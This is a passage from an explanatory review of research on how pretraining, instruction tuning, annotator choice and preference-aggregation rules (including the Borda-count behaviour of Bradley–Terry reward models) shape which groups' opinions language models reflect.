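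Agreement fell for every group largely because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, whereas people in every group disagree among themselves. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. On contentious topics, Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates. OpenAI's training had therefore shifted the model's typical opinion and removed most of the variety around it.

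AI21's feedback-trained model, however, behaved much like the base models, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. The groups that OpenAI's trained models matched best resembled InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and educated. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the annotators caused the match, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. The comparison also can't separate the effect of annotators' choices from that of the example answers used in training.

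### Agreement with opinion around the world

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the same score to 144 World Values Survey questions, using answers from people in 66 countries and regions. They tested eight finished models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and had each model give a percentage for each answer option.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. A model's score can also differ widely by country. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt.

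Some countries are easy to match because their opinions lie close to the world average. Liu, Kaneko and Chu therefore checked how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did. It did better than the average for some other rich countries and worse for most of the world, including Chile, despite Chile's high score.

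The study included no base models, so these figures show the outcome of training but not its cause. Egypt's low score could come from a shortage of Egyptian text, from example answers or from annotators. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its model was not especially close to Chinese opinion and showed much the same pattern across countries as GPT-4. This hints at a cause the two companies have in common, such as web text with a great deal of English in it, though it could also be similar example answers.

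The models can also represent more views than they express in English. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked DeepSeek-R1 the same questions in Chinese, its score with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850. Across ten countries, switching to a local language brought models closer to local opinion in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. An earlier study of one of Anthropic's Claude models found no such benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

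### What each stage of training changes

To separate the effects of each training stage, researchers need a model's intermediate versions, which commercial developers rarely release. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) therefore studied open models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They followed four chat models from their base versions, Llama 2 and Mistral (both with 7 billion parameters), through later training.

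The first test used transcripts of a guessing game. One player hints at a secret word without saying certain forbidden words, and the model has to guess it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. The base models got about 5 to 8% right in every dialect. Training Mistral on one set of example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Every group gained, and the base models had scored similarly across dialects mainly because they could hardly play the game. Preference training then changed the results much less, although one model, Zephyr, gained significantly on American English.

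Training improved performance in many languages other than English, although nobody had particularly aimed for this. On a reading test in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. Results were mixed on a second test, which involved finding the answer to a question in a passage. Of the four chat models, two improved in most languages, while Zephyr got worse in six of the nine. All four got worse in Bengali. The example answers used in training seem to explain the difference. About 13% of those for Tülu 2, one of the models that improved, were not in English, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's, even though Tülu 2's developers had meant to build an English assistant.

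To measure opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The Llama 2 base model's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans'. After training, Llama 2 Chat's answers were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians, and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to Chinese people. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly.

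Ryan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of human annotators' choices on this shift in any of the four chat models. Three learned from GPT-4's preferences. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from people's preferences, but Meta never released its intermediate version.

Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased language model. They tested the reward model used to train Starling, a chat model, on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model scored each of 181 countries as the answer. Its ranking correlated with Americans' opinions of foreign countries in Gallup polls, at 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did. They suggest that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up during training.

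Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, repeated the stage-by-stage comparison with a larger and newer model, testing how well it could answer as other people. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, giving the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The model had to predict that person's answer to a survey question. The test comprised 10,000 predictions across six questions and twelve countries.

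Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by that of people's real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The base model is Llama 3.1 70B, and the later stages are versions of Tülu 3, which is built from it.

| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
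|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Training on example answers removed about half of the overall spread and opened a gap between the Western countries and the rest (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). Preference training restored a little of the spread, so whoever supplied the preferences for Tülu 3 didn't cause the narrowing.

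The base model's variety was partly real, because its overall distribution of answers was closer to people's than that of any other model Ziaei tested. Some of the variety may have been noise, since the base model's errors were larger on average than those of the later versions. The ratio also needn't be 1, because a short profile doesn't determine what someone thinks. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser who had to name one answer per person would reach only about 0.31. The gap between the two groups of countries is stronger evidence of a problem, because it appeared only after training. But it doesn't appear in every model. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap was at most 0.08.

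Some lost variety is also deliberate, or at least welcome. One of the six questions asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. GPT-4o predicted "never justifiable" for every respondent in all eleven countries with data, while Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). That fails as a survey prediction, but few developers would want a chatbot's advice to reflect the full range of answers.

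### Why preference training often changes little

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, which let them control the training data. They trained each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular sets of example answers. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

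In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts in values were unintended.

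Bhatia and colleagues then added preference training with two standard datasets, one of the early Anthropic annotators' choices and one of GPT-4's judgements. The models' positions on abortion stayed fairly stable with both. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect on values minimal, which is a little too strong for some of their results. With the GPT-4 data, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the algorithm. Most of the changes were still well below the 0.38 from WildChat.

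Their explanation is that the two answers in a comparison usually express similar values. The chosen answer may be clearer or more detailed, but it rarely takes a different position on immigration. An annotator who wants less immigration cannot express that view if both answers are neutral. Ali and colleagues also cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries and 21 language models, which found that the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences.

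To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides and always marked the supportive one as preferred. DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model barely changed it, mainly because of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Weakening that penalty moved values further. Preference training can therefore change a model's values, but only if the answers differ in values and the algorithm allows the change.

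A reward model should reflect annotators' preferences, but it also partly reflects the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama ones tend to favour words about agency (roughly, a person's drive and competence), and the Gemma ones words about communion (warmth and connection to others). The base models differ in the same way before any preference training. Both companies are American, and the difference doesn't show a bias towards any country.

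Later training doesn't always push models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests whether models side with a cultural norm or an individual's own preference when the two conflict. After instruction tuning, Llama moved furthest towards personal preference and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards cultural norms. If preference training always spread Western individualism, all four should have moved towards personal preference.

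### Training on different people's ratings

The most direct way to measure annotators' influence is to train copies of a model on different groups' judgements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive. The German participants saw translations of the same material.

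On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants for emotional awareness. These percentages are differences in odds, as the regression tables in the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) show. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree. If half of white participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

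Living in Germany rather than the United States made no statistically significant difference on any of the five measures. Both countries are rich and Western, so this doesn't rule out larger differences elsewhere. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, but not on German and American ratings.

For each comparison, the study used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black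 participants'.

Ali and colleagues also varied technical choices. The table sets their effects on toxicity beside the effect of the annotators' gender.

| Change | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's verdict | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, when training for two goals at once | 0.139 |
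| Every rating instead of only unanimous verdicts | 0.203 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The choice of algorithm affected toxicity about four times as much as the annotators' gender did. For emotional awareness, DPO beat GRPO by only 0.055, which is about the same as the effect of politics or ethnicity.

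The amount of data may explain some of the larger effects. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so taking one verdict per answer discards most of the data, and keeping only unanimous verdicts leaves roughly 250 answers. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than a majority vote (0.158). Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects the view of one person in three who found an answer toxic.

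Black and conservative participants rated answers higher for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous ratings change a model less during training. Another is that GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may be closer to how white liberals judge emotional awareness. Two experts agreed with its scores in 85% of the cases they checked, but that doesn't show whether Black or conservative users would agree. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a model served the people whose ratings trained it any worse.

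### How much can be charged to annotators?

In the open models that researchers have tracked through each stage of training, most of the narrowing happened before preference training began, and annotators' choices account for little of it. When Ali and colleagues changed only the group of annotators, the models shifted by three to five percentage points. That is enough to matter to some users but much smaller than the shifts that training on example answers produced in other experiments, although the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

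The annotators may have had more influence than their choices suggest, because some also write example answers, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. If a narrow group writes the examples, its values can enter the model during training on those examples, the stage that seems to matter most. For many open models, though, another language model wrote the examples.

Nobody outside the companies can make the same calculation for the leading commercial models, which may use far more human preference data than the open models did. The effect of instructions is unknown even for open models, because Ali and colleagues gave all participants the same definitions and none of the other studies varied the instructions separately.

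The small effect of annotators also depends on the answers they are given to compare. Bhatia and colleagues' artificial pairs moved a model's position on immigration by about half of the scale, while ordinary pairs rarely let annotators express a position. If a company hired annotators in Lagos and Cairo but gave them the same two American-sounding answers to compare, it would probably get a very similar model.

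## Would recruiting more widely be enough?

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If the model offers four secular replies, a devout annotator picks the best of them, and the data record only that she preferred one secular reply to the other three.

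The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, set out to measure how much narrower the range of models' answers is than the range people would choose from.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, mostly everyday ones such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for a funny toast to give at an ex-boyfriend's wedding.

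Participants picked one of four short answers to each prompt, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The other three were meant to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one between them. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They then averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, these averages were spread widely around the midpoint.

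Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced answer that participants had seen. In English, almost all the models had average scores in the secular-rational, self-expression quarter of the map. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people's scores were above the lowest model score on both axes. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. The Claude models tested date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

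The 41% is easy to misread because people's scores leave out every choice of the default answer. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other countries in between. Random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, so that side had two of the four answers. But these choices mean that many people were happy with the kind of answer models already give.

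Each participant saw about seven prompts per axis, so excluding the default picks also left only three to five choices per person on each axis. With so few choices, someone who chose at random among the other three answers could easily land far from the midpoint. If the boundary lay at the midpoint on both axes, 37 to 40% of such random choosers would fall on the models' side, which is close to the reported 41%. We therefore can't use that figure to estimate how many people hold values that models neglect. The totals are better evidence, because people who passed over the default picked traditional answers about as often as secular ones, while models rarely wrote traditional answers.

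The scores were also distributed similarly in all five countries. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separate countries well when a survey asks about God or abortion, but they hardly separated these five when people were choosing between things like productivity tips. For everyday requests, a developer might find most of the relevant variety within a single country, as long as the answers people choose from differ.

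### Four answers that say the same thing

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by running the model several times on the same prompt at a chosen temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into picking each next word. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!" and asked about much the same thing.

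On average across the models, only 15% of such sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues report that such answers were missing in 60 to 80% of cases, but the averages imply 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones. They also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that raising the temperature did not steadily increase the range of values in the answers. A higher temperature can change "What's on your mind?" to "What's been on your mind?" without changing the values the answer expresses.

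Independent draws are an inefficient way to include rare answers. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four has a $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$ chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take about 22 draws, far more than an annotator can sensibly compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four answers in a single output, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model has its earlier answers in context as it writes each new one, so a secular first answer makes another secular answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Although the instruction doesn't name any values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's answers now included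 a suggestion to work for just five minutes, and another included the remark that life isn't all about productivity.

Even so, four sets in ten had no traditional answer. The method also depends on what the model has learned about diverse values, and a religious answer written on request may be a caricature that religious people dislike. Comparisons also seem to work best on the model's usual answers, so the method may make them less effective.

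### Can training pick up a preference from such answers?

To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. Llama 3.3 70B generated one set by independent sampling and another by negatively correlated sampling. The third set was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models.

In this experiment, GPT-4o was used in place of human annotators and always picked the answer closest to one value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means training did not move the model towards the chosen value. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, after it was trained on the preferred answers and then with DPO.

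| Value the annotator always favoured | One model, independent answers | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Even an annotator with a perfectly consistent taste for traditional answers had no effect when a single model generated the candidate answers independently. Using 21 models helped only a little, because their answers mostly reflected the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary candidate answers. That is slightly too strong, since PRISM's answers moved the model some way towards survival values. But negatively correlated answers from one model worked much better than ordinary answers from 21.

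The researchers also tried three other methods: training on the preferred answers alone, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and putting ten preferred answers in the prompt without training. Most results followed the same pattern. Prompting was the weakest method, and for survival values in the smaller model it did worse with negatively correlated answers than with PRISM's (43% against 49%). The GRPO results are harder to compare because the researchers often had to apply a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model, which itself limits how far values can move. They did this because some models trained on ordinary answers collapsed into refusing or answering "no".

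GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the results. This suits an experiment on whether a model can learn a preference from the data, even if GPT-4o's standard for "traditional" is slightly off. But the experiment doesn't show that a traditional person would prefer the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they measured the benefit of the new sampling method on only two of the many axes of value on which people differ.

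### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated answers and Llama's default. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. The researchers instructed annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

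Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. PRISM and Anthropic's early dataset have only one annotator per prompt.

Recruitment was still hard, even for Meta, which paid \$28 to \$90 an hour. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions, which excluded much of the population in four of the five countries. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches target figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

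### Counting some annotators more than others

If a pool has too few people of some kind, a developer can give more weight to those it has. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery under quotas so that they resemble the public. The lottery draws only from panels that meet the quotas and makes the smallest of any person's chances of selection as large as possible.

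Their pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons, and their target was the adult population of the United States. They set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all of them had 145 members.

They tried two ways of using the lottery. One was to draw a single panel and train only on its members' choices. The other kept everyone's choices but weighted each person by the chance of being drawn:

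$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the pool, $k$ the size of the panel, $s_i$ person $i$'s chance of selection, and $L_i(\theta)$ the average training loss on that person's comparisons. Suppose one quota reserves 15 seats for a group with 20 people in the pool, and another reserves 15 seats for a group with 300. Each member of the small group has a 75% chance of selection and each member of the large group has a 5% chance, so each member of the small group counts 15 times as much in the weighted loss. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

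They trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had drawn up in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the model trained on the panel beat the one trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time. The weighted version won only 52.0% of the time.

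This gap is puzzling because the two methods have the same target. Sana and colleagues drew just one panel, which may have done well by chance. Repetition also differed greatly because every model was trained for the same number of steps. The panel's 5,737 comparisons each came up about 20 times, while those in the full dataset came up twice. A third model, trained on PRISM's own representative American sample, came second, with each comparison repeated about 12 times. The researchers retrained the panel model and this third model for fewer steps and the order held, but the panel's comparisons still came up about 12 times each. A panel of 145 people drawn without quotas would have shown how much of the gain came from representativeness, but the study's main comparison did not include one.

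The weighted model's small advantage is therefore the safer estimate, though some of it may come from a second change. The weighted method also prevents people who made many comparisons from having more influence, which training on the full dataset does not do.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members had been recruited in the United States. The others had the right age, religion or education to fill an American quota but lived elsewhere, so the method assumes that a British Protestant can stand in for an American one. Weighting some members heavily also magnifies their personal quirks, which matter a lot when most disagreement is between people of the same culture. The candidate answers still came from PRISM, so no weighting could recover a preference for an answer nobody had seen.

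### Asking native speakers

Some cultural failures are plain mistakes. Models often describe *laowai*, a Chinese word for foreigners, as disrespectful, although it is usually neutral. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, from existing datasets and native speakers. The native speakers looked for customs that locals take for granted by searching social media for posts about culture shock.

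Nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated how well answers from nine models fitted the culture, on a ten-point scale. Nine other raters scored a sample of the same answers, and the two groups agreed closely. For each question, Guo and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers for training. These pairs contrasted clearly without any special sampling because the models' knowledge differed.

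They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to score the responses from 1 to 10 against reference answers. On Chinese questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.8 to 4.9 and Google's Gemma 2 9B from 6.5 to 6.9. The native speakers' ratings usually improved the models more than general preference datasets did, some of which were much larger. There were exceptions, such as Llama in Arabic, where a translated general dataset worked just as well.

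Guo and colleagues argue that preference training helps models that already know something about a culture and does little for weak ones. Mistral 7B fits this account because it started low and barely improved. But Llama also started low in Chinese, and it gained more than any other model. The Japanese results are clearer. CARE raised Llama's score from 2.6 to 3.1, while a version of Llama with additional training on Japanese text scored 5.7 before CARE and 6.0 after. Most of the improvement came from text and example answers, and preferences added a little more.

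Nine people could do this job because the questions mostly have answers that locals agree on. Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Even the questions about opinions are mild, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. A good answer is that some do and many don't. Small teams of native speakers can therefore correct a model's ignorance of a culture, but the study doesn't show how to handle disagreement within a culture.

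### Turning a survey into preferences

Developers can't easily recruit annotators everywhere, but survey organisations already interview people in most of the world. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. It keeps 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as what matters most in raising children. It leaves out questions about facts and personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone goes to church.

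The first release covers 100 people in each of 20 countries, chosen to match the national mix of age, sex and education. For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's profile and survey answers and wrote five imaginary requests for advice. For each request, it wrote one reply the person should like and one they should dislike. A second step expanded these replies into full chatbot answers. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five requests per group make 410,000. All the comparisons are in English.

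To check that the generated comparisons preserved national differences, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the generated comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with the finding that Americans, Indians and Brazilians made similar choices in the Community Alignment survey, because the classifier could combine many small differences on questions about religion, family and work, and its five countries included Japan and Zimbabwe. Knowing a person's country may help a developer predict how she sees her duty to her parents, but give almost no help in predicting what she wants from a travel recommendation.

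Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested the copies with 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a different study that measured nine cultural dimensions among middle managers in 62 societies. One dilemma is whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. The average gap between a model's position and its country's fell by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the gap by at most 6%.

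People in three of the countries also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They picked the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the difference was not statistically significant. They picked the PLURAL model's answer over that of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. These figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most.

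The five trained models were also much more alike than the five countries. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, while training on example answers preserved 30%. Part of each model's improvement may therefore be shared by all five rather than specific to its country. Testing the Japanese model against India's profile would help settle this.

### Is the typical answer the one people want?

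Evaluators in the PLURAL study had to say which answer was more typical of values in their country, not which one they would want. An Indian woman might recognise an answer as typical of India because it tells her to defer to her father-in-law, and dislike it for the same reason. One evaluator called an answer "quintessentially Indian", which could mean that it was accurate or that it was a stereotype. Agarwal and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A model that assumes every user holds the national average will stereotype people, while one that ignores national tendencies will miss real differences.

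PLURAL's data include each respondent's profile, so a developer could train on individuals or smaller groups, but the experiments used the data only to produce a national model. For everyday requests, offering a choice of answers or asking the user seems safer than inferring their values from their location.

PLURAL also relies on a language model to guess people's preferences. The woman whose survey answers went into the data never saw the two chatbot replies, and the model decided which one she would like. In PRISM, people's stated values only weakly predicted their choices, so we can't assume that someone who values obedience in children wants a chatbot to recommend it. Generated data can cover countries where it is hard to recruit people, but the same difficulty makes the data hard to check. The recruitment platform had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for the human test.

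A model that represents a culture's values more accurately can also give worse advice. Agarwal and colleagues kept the survey's answers whatever they were, so if a respondent thought bribery justifiable, or believed that men have more right to a job than women, the data include persuasive arguments for that view. Training barely changed the models' responses on gender equality, perhaps because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change. By the study's measure, this is a failure to represent some countries, but many people there would be glad of it.

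How serious this conflict is depends partly on who bears the consequences. Advice on which gifts cause offence can follow local custom without harming anyone, but advice that a woman should give up her job to a man affects someone who may not share the majority's view and didn't ask the question. Wider recruitment and better surveys can show how many people hold each view, but someone still has to decide which of these views a model should act on. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they don't recommend training models to follow every preference the models can learn.

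## What does one reward model do with groups that disagree?

When annotators disagree, a single score has to favour some of them over others. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons rarely choose a rule for this, because the Bradley–Terry loss already contains one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model fitted to data with "hidden context" ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income or religion.

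### The voting rule inside the loss

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. When no change to any score can reduce the loss, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The right side adds up the shares of annotators who preferred $a$ to each other answer $b$, and the left side is the reward model's prediction of that total. The prediction increases with $r(a)$, so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

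The proof assumes unlimited comparisons in which every pair of answers appears equally often. It also assumes that each answer's score can take any value, regardless of the scores of similar answers. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose a grieving user asks for comfort and the candidate answers are A, which is secular, B, which is secular with a brief mention of faith, and C, which is wholly religious. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator is consistent, and 60% prefer A to either alternative, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But the reward model scores B highest, because B's win shares against the other two answers add up to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and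 0.4 for C. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model scores B above A, even though a majority prefers A, because no three scores can reproduce the preference shares for all three pairs. If C had not been among the options, A would have scored higher than B.

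Pooling therefore doesn't always favour the majority. B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. If each step down a person's ranking lowers their satisfaction by the same amount, B also gives the higher average satisfaction. But A gives the higher average if the 60% care a great deal about getting A and hardly distinguish B from C. Rankings alone can't settle which average is higher, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another.

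Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count fails badly. A chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out.

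Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average satisfaction produce the same ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition may roughly hold for differences in taste about wording, but it fits poorly when people compare a religious answer that some love and others find intrusive with a bland one that nobody minds.

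### The other answers help decide who wins

C's influence is an example of a more general problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count, and that the result depends on how often each candidate answer appears, even with unlimited data. In the example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, even if nobody's opinion changes.

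Many language models rarely write religious answers, and this affects how the other two kinds of answer rank against each other. A developer who adds religious answers to give religious annotators a real choice may also change the ranking of the answers that were already there.

Near-duplicate answers cause further problems when annotators choose from longer lists. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, simulated a population in which 60% prefer concise explanations, 40% prefer verbose ones, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the same style. The model learned to be concise when trained on choices between pairs, but verbose when trained on choices from longer lists.

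Splitting the vote can produce this reversal. If a list has nine concise answers and one verbose one, the 40% who prefer verbose answers all pick the same one, while the 60% who prefer concise answers split their votes among nine, so each gets less than 7%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to lists treats the verbose answer as six times as popular as each concise one. It assumes that the ratio between two answers' popularity doesn't depend on what else is on the list, which is false when some answers are near-copies.

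A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the grief example, the 60% could claim to prefer C to B. B's total would then fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about. Paid annotators who see one pair at a time would struggle to exploit it, but an organised group of users giving feedback through a public chatbot might succeed.

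### How training amplifies a split

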